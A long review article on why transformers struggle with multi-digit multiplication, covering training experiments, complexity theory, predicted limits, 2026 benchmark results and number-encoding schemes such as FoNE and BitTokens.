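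In the thousands column of 8331 × 5015, ordinary training gives the network only the correct digit, 9. The extra term gives it the running sum, 49. The sum is more useful because 9, 49 and 79 all end in the digit 9 but produce different carries.

With this hint, the two-layer network got 99% of products right without seeing written steps. (The paper's introduction calls this perfect accuracy.) It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, ending with the hundred-thousands digit. Its attention formed a similar tree, although one head also attended to all the necessary digits at once.

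The experiment supports the diagnosis, since guiding the network towards the missing running sums was enough to get it unstuck. It is less useful as a remedy, because someone has to know the schoolbook method and supply those sums. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their fix applies only to this task.

### Does standard training always fail?

Bai and colleagues also argue that a larger network would not help. They cite their own 12-layer test and a 2-billion-parameter model that, they say, still levelled off at 95% after fine-tuning. The 95% figure comes from *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), where it supports nearly the opposite conclusion.

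Yang and colleagues trained this model, called MathGLM, from scratch on 50 million arithmetic problems. Its training data broke long expressions into single operations, but it wrote the product of two numbers directly, highest digit first. On four-digit products, accuracy rose from 79.7% with 10 million parameters to 90.0% with 500 million and 94.9% with 2 billion. On five-digit products, it rose from 41.6% to 59.6% and then 89.9% at the same sizes. Accuracy did not plateau over this range. The researchers presented these results as evidence against the belief that language models cannot do such calculations without a calculator.

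A much smaller model can do even better with the right data. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained networks the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch on 300,000 products, with one to five digits in each operand and no intermediate steps. They tested two changes to the number format, padding shorter numbers with zeros so that each place value always had the same position, and reversing the digits of the product. Four-digit accuracy was 8% in the ordinary format, 73% with padding, 28% with reversal and 100% with both. When the training data included operands of up to 15 digits, a model using both changes was almost perfect up to 12 digits by 12 and got 84% right at 15 by 15.

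The table compares results on four-digit products when training included no partial products or running sums.

| Work | Model | Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 2 or 12 layers | 80,800, all with four-digit operands | about 1% |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, pretrained | 808,000, all with four-digit operands | 29% |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 million parameters | 50 million, many operations | 79.7% |
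| Yang and colleagues | 2 billion parameters | 50 million, many operations | 94.9% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-2 Small size | 300,000, one to five digits, padded and reversed | 100% |

These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. But the number format alone cannot explain the gap between the first and last rows, because Bai and colleagues also reversed the product and used operands of equal length. Shen and colleagues mixed in shorter numbers, and they suggest that a model can learn the rule from easy cases and extend it to harder ones if both have the same format. If so, a network that sees only four-digit operands has no easier cases to learn from. Shen and colleagues also used a larger network than the two-layer one and trained it for 300 passes through the data.

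Training on mixed lengths also helped in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024). A small transformer trained on operands of two, three and four digits got 80.5% of four-digit products right. It got no five-digit products right, so it had not learned a general algorithm. But the failure that Bai and colleagues explain is clearly specific to particular training set-ups, which is narrower than their title suggests.

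### Is the layout to blame?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the long-range dependency arises from how researchers set up the problem rather than from multiplication itself. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits and a carry. Wei argues that distant digits have to interact only because researchers write the problem as a single line and have a transformer process it in a fixed number of layers.

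To demonstrate this, Wei arranges two binary numbers as a grid in which the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ contains $a_i \times b_j$. At each step, values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, so all partial products with the same place value end up in the same cell. Each cell in the first column keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell. Every cell needs no information from beyond its immediate neighbours. For 5 × 7 in three-bit numbers, the grid settles on 35 after six steps.

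A neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies one rule to every cell, learned this procedure with 321 parameters. Wei trained it on numbers of two to six bits. In tests on random pairs, it made no errors at any length up to 4,096 bits, where the product can have 2,467 decimal digits, a result one would expect from a general algorithm.

However, the automaton has three advantages that a transformer answering 8331 × 5015 directly lacks. Its grid starts with every partial product in the right place. Its training examples, generated by the correct rule, show the right next state for each grid, which is closer to teaching written steps than to giving questions and answers. The network can also take more steps for longer numbers, about $n + 2$ for $n$ bits.

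Layout alone was not enough either. Wei gave transformers the same grids and training, and they learned to predict a single step perfectly. But when they had to apply the step repeatedly on grids larger than those in training, their accuracy fell to 0%. Wei attributes the drop to attention weights that change with grid size, and argues that layout and architecture have to suit each other.

The two papers are therefore easier to reconcile than the reply implies. Wei shows that multiplication has a simple local procedure under suitable conditions, while Bai and colleagues describe what a transformer has to learn when the problem is written as a line of text. Their attention tree partly substitutes for the grid by storing partial products at separate positions and then collecting the ones that belong together. Wei tested only binary numbers. In decimal, a partial product can be as large as 81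 instead of 1. Wei expects this to complicate the encoding but not to make the procedure less local.

### Fixed depth and what a network can learn

For long enough numbers, the schoolbook method needs more consecutive steps than a fixed number of layers allows, but other methods do much more of the work in parallel.

Complexity theorists study this with circuits of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value, much like an artificial neuron. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a constant number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Multiplication of two $n$-bit numbers is in this class. A circuit can compute all $n^2$ partial products in parallel, and threshold gates can then add many of them at once.

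Threshold gates matter because multiplication involves counting. For example, in 1011 × 1111 = 1,123,221, the thousands digit, 3, is the number of ones in 1011. Circuits of the same kind with only AND, OR and NOT gates can add two long numbers, but they cannot count well enough to multiply them.

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang et al., 2024) applies these ideas to transformers that write a number a few digits at a time. It proves that a transformer with a constant number of layers can multiply $n$-digit numbers if its width grows as $n^2$ and the precision of its internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. With fixed precision, the width would have to grow faster than any power of $n$. For addition, fixed precision and a width that grows as $n^2$ are enough.

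So fixed depth alone does not prevent a transformer from multiplying directly. These theorems describe what happens as numbers grow without limit, so they are weak evidence about whether a given network can multiply four-digit numbers. The experiment by Bai and colleagues is better evidence, because the same two-layer network failed after standard training and succeeded after a different kind. The network could therefore represent a solution that standard training did not find.

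Amiri and colleagues offer a general reason why training might miss such solutions. They build on Hahn and Rofin (2024), who showed that when an output depends on very many input bits, a transformer can represent it only with weights so finely balanced that a small change ruins the answer. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, rarely finds such a balance for long inputs. Written steps help because each one depends on only a few earlier tokens.

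They also prove a limit on how far a model can shorten its written working. The proof covers an idealised transformer with a bounded number of layers and heads, in which each head attends to exactly one position. To compute the middle bit of the product of two $N$-bit numbers, such a model must write a number of steps at least proportional to $N$ in the worst case. The schoolbook method takes about $N^2$ steps, and they found a way to compute the whole product in about $N \log N$.

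The proof does not directly apply to real transformers because they spread their attention over many positions. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model could learn to use fewer steps. They expect methods that gradually remove written steps to reach the architecture's limits as problems grow. GPT-2 Small could multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps, but not eleven-digit numbers. This fits their expectation, although the network's small size or unstable training could also explain it.

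## What arithmetic limits were predicted?

People have predicted the limits of language model arithmetic from circuits, test scores and transformer theory. A circuit shows how one model calculates, so predicting what other models will fail to do requires a further inference. A prediction can be checked only if it is clear how the model has to answer, which models the prediction covers and what result would contradict it. Most of the statements below are vague on at least one of these points, and none sets a date.

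### Limits inferred from circuits

In October 2024, Nikankin and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that improving models' mathematics "may require fundamental changes to training and architectures" rather than activation steering, which adjusts a finished model's internal activity while it runs. The claim is therefore mainly about which repairs are likely to work. Pythia learned its heuristics early and kept reinforcing them, so the researchers suggested that training may tie a model to the simple strategies it finds first. They did not know whether regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, would help.

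The prediction is hard to test because it specifies no accuracy or number length, and it's unclear which changes count as fundamental. If a new stage of training on worked problems made a model much better at arithmetic, readers could disagree about whether that confirmed or refuted the prediction. The evidence for it came from four models giving single-token answers. The clearest results against it would be reliable arithmetic from activation steering alone, or from a model whose architecture and training had hardly changed.

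In February 2025, Baeumel and colleagues made a much more precise prediction by extending their one-column lookahead to sums with more than two operands. More operands allow larger carries. With four, the carry from the ones column can be as large as 3, so the tens digits alone do not determine the carry into the hundreds whenever their sum ends in 7, 8 or 9.

Their example is 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901. The tens digits add up to 28. If the carry from the ones column is 0 or 1, the carry into the hundreds is 2, and if it is 2 or 3, the carry into the hundreds is 3. A model without information from the ones column has to guess whether the answer starts with 8 or 9.

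Four digits can have 37 different totals, from 0 to 36, and nine of these force a guess. Baeumel and colleagues therefore predicted that models would get this digit right with probability

$$\frac{28 \times 1 + 9 \times 0.5}{37} = 0.878$$

compared with 0.974 for two operands. As in the two-operand case, the calculation treats all totals as equally likely. With random digits, a total is equally likely to end in any digit, so a model would have to guess 30% of the time and would be right 85% of the time. By the same reasoning, the figure for eleven operands, the most they tested, is 55%.

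They also predicted that Llama 3, which writes a six-digit sum as two three-digit tokens, would account for a carry that starts in the hundreds column when it writes the first token, but miss one that starts in the tens. It should therefore have trouble with 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where a carry starts in the tens and continues past the hundreds because the hundreds digits add up to 9.

These predictions concern direct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The paper sometimes uses broader wording, describing the models as "inherently limited" in its abstract and referring to a weakness in current language models generally in its conclusion. But Baeumel and colleagues left open whether larger models have a longer lookahead and whether training could extend it. If another model's first-digit accuracy were well above the predicted figures, that would be evidence against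 the mechanism in that model, but it would not show how the three original models work.

Bai and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that "scaling does not help" with multiplication, meaning that a 12-layer network did no better than a two-layer one after standard training on products of four-digit numbers. A larger network that succeeded with the same data and training method would contradict their claim.

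In their introduction, Bai and colleagues name Llama 3.2 90B and GPT-4 as models that still fail at such products. They add in a footnote that some recent proprietary models do solve them but "may rely on tool-use". They also expected someone to find a general remedy for the training problem, so their paper is a poor source for the claim that the limit is permanent.

The press coverage broadened this claim. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, "even state-of-the-art systems fail" at four-digit multiplication, and a model with standard training stays stuck "no matter how long it trains or how large it scales". But the experiments used at most 12 layers and 60 passes through the data. The article also omits the footnote about proprietary models.

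It also changes the diagnosis by attributing the failure to an architecture that can't store and retrieve intermediate results, although the same architecture succeeded when trained differently. A second version, from the University of Chicago's computer science department, keeps more of the paper's technical terms but repeats the claims about architecture and scale almost word for word. Both versions do mention that the researchers expect more general solutions.

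### Limits inferred from test scores

In *Math is hard*, published in October 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models do not learn multiplication at all. He cited Yang and colleagues' MathGLM, which did far better than ChatGPT but became less accurate as the numbers got longer, while a calculator would have scored 100% throughout.

Marcus inferred that the model generalises by similarity, doing well on problems close to its training examples and worse where those examples are sparse. Marcus wrote that the "LLM never induces such an algorithm" for multiplication and that "LLMs on their own remain stuck". In the early 1990s, Marcus and Steven Pinker had made a similar argument about English past tenses. They held that children learn irregular verbs by similarity but regular ones by an abstract rule that the neural networks of the time could not learn.

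Marcus's claim covers language models without outside help, and he allowed that a hybrid system might work. The claim does not distinguish between answering directly and writing out the steps. A model without tools whose accuracy stayed near 100% as the numbers grew would count strongly against it. The evidence does not fully support the claim as worded, because a model using an unreliable algorithm would also make more errors on longer numbers.

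Dziri, Lu and colleagues proposed a more detailed explanation in *Faith and Fate* (2023). According to Zhang's summary in *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), transformers memorise fragments of calculations from their training data and match new problems against them. They do well when those fragments were common in training and fail badly otherwise. On this account, familiarity matters more than problem length, so the strongest counterexample would be reliable success on problems whose intermediate steps are rare in the training data.

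By February 2026, Bie and colleagues had tested much stronger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Bigger models were generally better at adding long numbers, but all of them made many mistakes as the numbers approached 100 digits. Bie and colleagues concluded that "scaling alone is not likely to solve the problem". They thought tools or training aimed at arithmetic could probably fix this weakness, but expected that reliable addition without specialised tools would need new model designs, data and training strategies.

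Their own error model helps to show what kind of limit this is. They call a column a close carry if its total is exactly 9 or 10, where a model can easily carry wrongly. If the model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $n$ of them right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

The AI researcher Yann LeCun had earlier used the same formula for errors in language models generally. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 20. An error rate of 1% per close carry gives 82% accuracy on such sums, and 0.05% gives 99%. Under the formula, accuracy falls as the numbers get longer, but there is no length at which models must fail. Scaling could keep lowering $p$ without ever bringing it to zero. Whether that would "solve the problem" depends on how long the numbers are and how many errors are acceptable.

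The prompt asked for just the answer, but several of these models can reason before they reply, and the instruction may not have stopped them. The claim therefore applies to answers produced without code, whether or not the model reasoned first. Larger models of the same general kind would count against it if they added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly without code or training aimed at arithmetic.

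*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey from the same month, states more broadly that mathematics "has exposed fundamental limits in LLM reasoning". It cites work from 2023 and 2024 for the claim that models quickly fail as operands grow, especially in multiplication. It also notes that reliance on external tools has drawn attention away from what models can calculate by themselves.

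### A limit derived from the architecture

Zhang's own argument, from July 2025, is the broadest, because it is meant to apply to transformers of any size. In Zhang's example, 43 × 78 = 3354, attention at the equals sign can only combine information from the tokens so far. None of them contains 3354, so the MLP layers must produce it. Zhang considers MLPs built from ReLU neurons, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. The graph of such a network's output is made of flat pieces, so it can only approximate the curved surface $x \times y$. Training rewards only the right next token, and according to Zhang it fills these layers with memorised pairs of patterns and results.

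Zhang concludes that the failure is "not a limitation of scale, training data, or prompting techniques". The argument covers models without tools or written reasoning. Zhang expects reasoning models to face similar constraints but leaves that as a hypothesis.

However, a model only has to score 3354 above every other candidate, and over a limited range of whole numbers it can do that by approximating the surface closely enough. Zhang accepts that MLPs have the capacity to approximate multiplication, so the argument depends on the claim that training always leads to memorisation. Zhang also acknowledges that the analysis of ReLU networks may not apply to other designs, and Llama 3 uses a different design.

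To support the claim about memorisation, Zhang measured how closely the activity in each layer of LLaMA-2-7B resembled that in the final layer. The similarity rose gradually from about 0.07 to 0.48, across ten examples per operation. This is consistent with an answer assembled from stored patterns, but a step-by-step procedure could also produce a gradual rise. Zhang also cites the bag-of-heuristics study by Nikankin and colleagues, among others, as confirming that general arithmetic circuitry "does not exist" in language models. That study examined four models on short sums.

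Zhang lists testable predictions. The most relevant here is that models should handle variations on familiar formats but consistently fail on new ones. Zhang doesn't set a threshold for failure or define what counts as a new format.

Amiri and colleagues make a more limited prediction about training that removes written steps, and they do not say at what length such training would stop working.

### The claims side by side

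The table gives the conditions under which each claim applies and the kind of result that would count against it.

| Source | Evidence | How the model answers | Models covered | Claimed limit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, October 2023 | Test scores | Without tools | Language models on their own | They never learn a general multiplication algorithm | Accuracy that stays near 100% as numbers get longer |
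| Nikankin and colleagues, October 2024 | Circuits | Directly, in one token | Four studied, but worded for language models generally | Better mathematics may need fundamental changes | Reliable arithmetic from steering, or with little change in training and architecture |
| Baeumel and colleagues, February 2025 | Probes and test scores | Directly | Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 97.4% of first digits right with two operands, 87.8% with four | First-digit accuracy well above these figures |
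| Zhang, July 2025 | Theory, with support from circuits | Without tools or written working | Transformers trained on next-token prediction | No reliable exact arithmetic at any scale | Reliable direct answers, especially in unfamiliar formats |
| Bai and colleagues, September 2025 | Circuits and training experiments | Directly | Networks with 2 and 12 layers | More layers do not rescue standard training on four-digit products | A larger network that succeeds with the same data and training |
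| University of Chicago, press article | The work of Bai and colleagues | Not specified | State-of-the-art language models | They fail at four-digit products, whatever their size | A leading model that gets these products right |
| Bie and colleagues, February 2026 | Test scores | Asked for only the answer, without code | Current frontier models and larger successors | Scaling alone is unlikely to fix long addition | Larger models that add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly |

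Four of the papers in the table report looking inside models, though Zhang's does so mainly to support a theoretical argument. Of these, only the paper by Baeumel and colleagues makes a numerical forecast that a new test can check, and it relies on probes and error patterns rather than a full circuit. The two that others read as evidence of a general limit are the circuit papers by Nikankin and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues. A paper on mechanisms need not predict a limit. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, summarise their work on the helix purely as an account of how models add.

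### How commentators read the bag of heuristics

Melanie Mitchell (2025) wrote in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the brittleness of current models, their tendency to fail in unfamiliar situations, was "possibly due to" reliance on "bags of heuristics". Mitchell's main example was a small transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It seemed to track the board with many local rules, which would not easily carry over to a larger board. Mitchell briefly mentioned arithmetic as another case where researchers had found such rules.

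This suggestion is about a cause and doesn't specify an accuracy or number length. Mitchell added that people probably use heuristics too, alongside more abstract models of the world. In August 2026, on Quanta's *The Joy of Why* podcast, Mitchell argued that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, which is a reason for caution about claims of both ability and limits.

In spring 2025, the Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims drew a stronger conclusion in *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’*. Citing Mitchell's essays and research on navigation and arithmetic, Mims wrote that the work suggests "something fundamentally limiting about the underlying architecture" of AI models, and that their performance might be levelling off. Mims gave the example that models learn separate rules for multiplying numbers in different ranges, such as 200 to 210. This resembles the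 range heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found, but in their account many overlapping rules apply to each problem, and no range has its own multiplication method. Mims also acknowledged that models were getting better at mathematics.

The Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* objects to this kind of inference. It describes a common argument in which a critic grants that language models do impressive things, shows that they fail in a simple setting, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, and concludes that their successes elsewhere come from memorised examples or heuristics. That conclusion is weak because failing at long multiplication does not show how a model solves a different problem.

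*against llm reductionism* makes a related objection to calling language models "just" lookup tables or pattern matchers. Such descriptions contain some truth, but they seem to imply that models cannot generalise beyond their training data, a claim that needs separate evidence. The post cites experiments in which language models learned general algorithms.

A university teacher's post, *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025), argues that it is too generic to explain language models' arithmetic mistakes by saying, as many do, that the models predict likely text instead of following rules. People once used the same argument to explain why statistical systems would never master language. Since models now write fluent essays, the argument can't by itself explain why they still get sums wrong.

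Researchers can also accept the bag of heuristics without concluding that it limits what models can do. Naganna and colleagues built directly on it in July 2026, and they described language models as "powerful mathematical problem solvers" that can handle problems up to graduate level.

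## How accurate are models without written working?

The circuit studies mostly examined models that answer immediately, so direct answers are the fairest test of the limits people inferred from those studies. The most useful scores date from July 2026, when Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models the same 1,000 random multiplications of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten other problems with their answers but no steps, along with an instruction to reply with only the number. The table also includes nested arithmetic, which combines five to seven small operations.

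| Model | Developer | Four-digit products | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 77.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 70.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 69.6% | 11.0% |
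| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 61.0% | 31.5% |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 42.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 33.2% | 23.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 31.5% | 12.4% |

The top scores contradict the University of Chicago article's claim that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit products. They are also evidence against Zhang's argument that transformers of any size cannot do exact arithmetic reliably without written working. But GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 got only about a third of the products right, so someone who had tested only one of them could easily have reached the article's conclusion.

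Small gaps in the table could be chance, such as Qwen3.5's lead of eight problems in a thousand over GPT-5.5. The paper describes its margins of error as 95% intervals, but they match one standard error, so the real 95% intervals are about twice as wide. The models also chose each token partly at random, so they could answer wrongly even when the correct answer was the most probable.

### Was the answer really direct?

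Starting a model's reply with "Answer:" forces the model to write the number next, but the interfaces for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 do not allow this. For these models, Baherwani and colleagues could only switch off the reasoning setting and discard any reply that still contained steps. Discarding these replies can inflate a score because models are more likely to write steps for hard problems.

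This probably made little difference to the multiplication scores of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, since their margins of error are about what 1,000 answers would give. But on nested arithmetic, the margin for Opus 4.6 matches only about 400 answers, so its 61.7% score is probably from an easier set of problems than the other models faced. GPT-5.5 made so few mistakes that its rounded margins do not show how many answers counted.

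Qwen3.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 provide evidence of accurate direct multiplication that does not depend on GPT-5.5, because Baherwani and colleagues could start these models' replies. The best evidence comes from Qwen3.5, whose weights are public, so they could also run their own copy, which got 90.6% of the products right. That also deals with Bai and colleagues' suspicion that proprietary models use tools for such problems.

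The difference between 90.6% and 99.3% is a reason to treat these scores with caution. The problems were the same, and Baherwani and colleagues attribute the gap to how the outside provider ran the model. On nested arithmetic, the model scored 0.9% when they ran their own copy and 18.9% when they used the provider. They do not regard their table as a ranking, partly because they could not control how providers ran the models.

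The prompt mattered even more. Without the ten examples, the local copy of Qwen3.5 got none of the products right. Ten solved problems can hardly teach a model to multiply, so they probably showed it what kind of reply to give. Testing the model only without examples would have greatly understated what it can do.

These models also had the advantage of several forward passes for each product, whereas most circuit studies use single-token answers. But the digits already written give little information about the carries from the lower-order digits, and without written partial products or carries, each pass still has to do much of the multiplication internally.

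### Longer numbers and longer chains

Baherwani and colleagues write that they chose four-digit numbers because most models already get more than 90% of three-digit products right without reasoning, while five-digit products are too hard for frontier models. They give no scores for individual models on three or five digits, so it is unclear how much the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 drops at five digits.

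If GPT-5.5 used an algorithm with the same small chance of error for each partial product, its 98.5% accuracy on four-digit multiplication, which has sixteen partial products, would imply about 98% on five-digit multiplication, which has twenty-five. A collapse in accuracy at five digits would instead suggest a method that works only for shorter numbers.

Nested arithmetic is difficult in another way, because many operations need the result of an earlier one. One of the paper's examples is ((1 + 3) – (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder after division. The model has to reduce this to (4 – 1) × 2, then to 3 × 2, and then to 6 before it writes the first token of the answer. In a long multiplication, by contrast, a network can compute the partial products in parallel. This difference may be why Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 are excellent at long multiplication and poor at nested arithmetic. GPT-5.5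 did almost perfectly on both.

Accuracy is much lower on longer numbers. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested somewhat older models on 500 problems per operation, with numbers that had up to 15 significant digits and could include decimals. The table shows the share of exact answers with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum.

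| Model | Addition | Multiplication | Average tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 70.2% | 23.2% | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 20.6% | 101 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.6% | 20.2% | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.4% | 18.2% | 22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.0% | 15.6% | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 14.2% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 13.6% | 22 |

The two models with the best multiplication scores may have used intermediate steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro could still use up to 128 tokens for reasoning. Kimi K2 wrote 78 tokens per multiplication but only 13 per addition, so some of its replies probably included working. The other five models got between 13.6% and 20.2% of the multiplications right.

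Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, which appear in both sets of results, got 77.0% and 69.6% of the four-digit products right, but only 15.6% and 18.2% of these harder ones. A claim that a model can multiply therefore means little without the length of the numbers.

Even the wrong answers were often close. Kreitner and colleagues measured roughly what share of the 15 digits was right before the first error, and GPT-5 averaged 30.9%. That average counts exact answers as 100%. Without them, it is about 20%, or three correct digits.

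A third set of results is harder to interpret. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on a mixture of comparisons, conversions and calculations. With thinking set to the minimum, Gemini 3 scored 92.5% on shorter numbers and 63.4% on longer ones. It used no separate reasoning tokens, but its replies averaged 169 tokens, far more than most of these answers need, so some replies may have contained written working.

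### What changed between models?

Newer models are not always better than older ones from the same developer, a comparison that removes some of the other differences between models. GPT-5.5 scored 65 points higher on four-digit products than GPT-5.2, Qwen3.5 beat Qwen3 by 30 points, and GLM-5 beat GLM-4.7 by 11. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored six points lower than Opus 4.5. That drop is smaller than the gap between the two copies of Qwen3.5, so it may not reflect a real decline, but it shows no sign of progress. Llama 4 Maverick, which is older than both Opus models, scored higher than either.

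Model size is an obvious possible cause. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters and its predecessor has 235 billion, but the two generations also differ in other ways. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its GPT-5 models. The clearest evidence that size helps is that larger versions of MathGLM multiplied more accurately.

But model size cannot be the main explanation. Qwen3-235B has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as the smallest version of MathGLM, yet the smaller model got more four-digit products right because its developers had trained it specifically on arithmetic. A large model that multiplies badly probably has enough capacity to do better but lacks the training.

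Ordinary text is poor training for long multiplication because, according to Ni, it contains many small integers, dates and round numbers but few long operands or worked calculations. Ni cites earlier work in which arithmetic accuracy depended more on how often the operands appeared in the training data than on the size of the model. Singh and Strouse cite a similar result for GPT-J. They found no strong effect of this kind in GPT-3.5, though they could only estimate how common each number was because OpenAI had not released the training data.

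Developers can fill this gap with generated problems. Ni concludes that further training on varied numerical examples is one of the most dependable ways to improve a finished model. Kreitner and colleagues found that training small networks on easy problems before harder ones improved results for every number format they tried. This agrees with earlier evidence that mixing short and long operands helps a network learn to multiply.

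Developers also have a reason to train models to answer directly, since short replies cost less to produce. More or better arithmetic training is therefore the most plausible explanation for the jumps in accuracy of OpenAI's and Alibaba's models, but the evidence is indirect. Outsiders don't have the training data, so they cannot separate its effect from those of model size and architecture.

Tests on random problems cannot entirely rule out memorisation. Writing out all 81 million products of four-digit numbers would take about 1.6 billion tokens at 20 tokens each, a tiny part of a modern training set. It would be strange to do this on purpose, and a model would hardly need to store every product, but random test problems are only weak evidence of a general method when there are so few possible problems.

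### Does digit grouping still matter?

The way a model splits numbers into tokens had a large effect on its accuracy in 2023. The commas that helped GPT-3.5 add long numbers also raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.4% to 98.9%. Singh and Strouse found a much smaller effect in a version of GPT-4 released three months later, but a larger one again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they presume is a smaller model. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming an awkward grouping of digits.

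All Qwen models use single-digit tokens, so digit grouping does not explain the recent gains within that family. If GPT-5.5 groups digits in threes, as OpenAI's open models do, then models can multiply accurately with either format.

Comparing different companies' models cannot settle the question, because the models differ in many other ways. Singh and Strouse described the ideal experiment, which is to train the same model several times on the same data and change only the number tokens. They considered it too expensive for university researchers, but others have since tried it with small networks.

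In those networks, accuracy depends heavily on how digits are grouped into tokens. Kreitner and colleagues found that single-digit tokens consistently outperformed groups of up to three digits. In *FoNE*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch on multiplication. The networks got 81.21% of answers right with single-digit tokens and 8.05% with Llama 3.2's tokens, which hold up to three digits.

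Single-digit tokens probably improve accuracy in two ways. A network that works with single digits has only 100 possible pairs to learn, while one that works with three-digit groups has a million. Single-digit tokens also give the model more forward passes in which to produce the answer. A very large model with enough training may not need either advantage.

### Fourier features as number embeddings

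Another option, Fourier Number Embedding (FoNE), gives every number a single token, whatever its length. It builds in the periodic features that Zhou and colleagues had earlier found in GPT-2-XL, so the network does not have to learn them. Each digit gets its own circle, with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. In principle, the period-100 circle is enough to identify the last two digits, but 36 and 37 are only 3.6° apart on it, so the network needs the period-10 circle to tell them apart reliably.

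The network's output is a pair of coordinates for each digit. If $h_i$ is the pair for digit $i$, and $\phi(j,10)$ is the position of the digit $j$ on the circle with period 10, the program chooses

$$\hat y_i = \underset{j \in \{0,\dots,9\}}{\arg\max}\ h_i \cdot \phi(j,10)$$

which is the digit whose position best matches the output. All the digits of the answer come from one forward pass.

Zhou and colleagues compared this format with three others on products of up to eight digits.

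| Number format | Tokens for the longest number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 1 | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 8 | 81.21% |
| Llama 3.2's tokens | 3 | 8.05% |
| xVal | 1 | 0% |

The last format, xVal, represents a number by multiplying one learned vector by the number's value, which is too imprecise for exact answers. The 100% multiplication accuracy reported for FoNE in the paper's abstract applies to operands of up to three digits.

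In a separate multiplication test, changing the basic period from 10 to 5 cut accuracy from 99.95% to 3.67%. A circle with period 5 puts 2 and 7 in the same place, so the network could not tell them apart.

FoNE also needed far less data, reaching 99% accuracy on addition of six-digit decimals with 6,400 training examples, while the usual formats needed 409,600. In the published version, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that a 38-million-parameter network using FoNE beat a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model at addition, subtraction and multiplication. With each number split into groups of five digits, an eight-layer network added numbers of up to 60 digits in a single forward pass with 97.42% accuracy.

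### Are circles suited to multiplication?

Kreitner and colleagues argue that Fourier embeddings suit addition but not multiplication. To add two numbers, a network can rotate each circle separately. To multiply them, it needs the product of every pair of digits, but all circles except the smallest mix several digits. The position of 36 on the circle with period 100, for example, depends on both the 3 and the 6. Kreitner and colleagues conclude that the network must recover the separate digits, multiply them, add the partial products with their carries, and then turn the result back into positions on circles.

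Logarithms would avoid this, because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, but they would make addition difficult. Kreitner and colleagues tried and failed to build a system that used both representations.

In tests by Kreitner and colleagues, FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. They used numbers with up to 15 significant digits and trained each network on several tasks and ordinary text at once. Their result does not contradict FoNE's 98.56% in the original paper, where the operands had at most four digits and the networks learned one operation at a time. Working through separate digits seems to be manageable for short numbers. Bai and colleagues' network, which also represented digits with Fourier features, multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly.

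As an alternative, Kreitner and colleagues propose BitTokens, which store a number in the 64-bit format that computers use for decimals. One bit gives the sign, 11 give a power of two and 52 give the significant digits. The network receives each bit as a separate coordinate, so it does not have to separate the digits first. The product of two bits is 1 only if both are 1, a simple rule for a network to learn.

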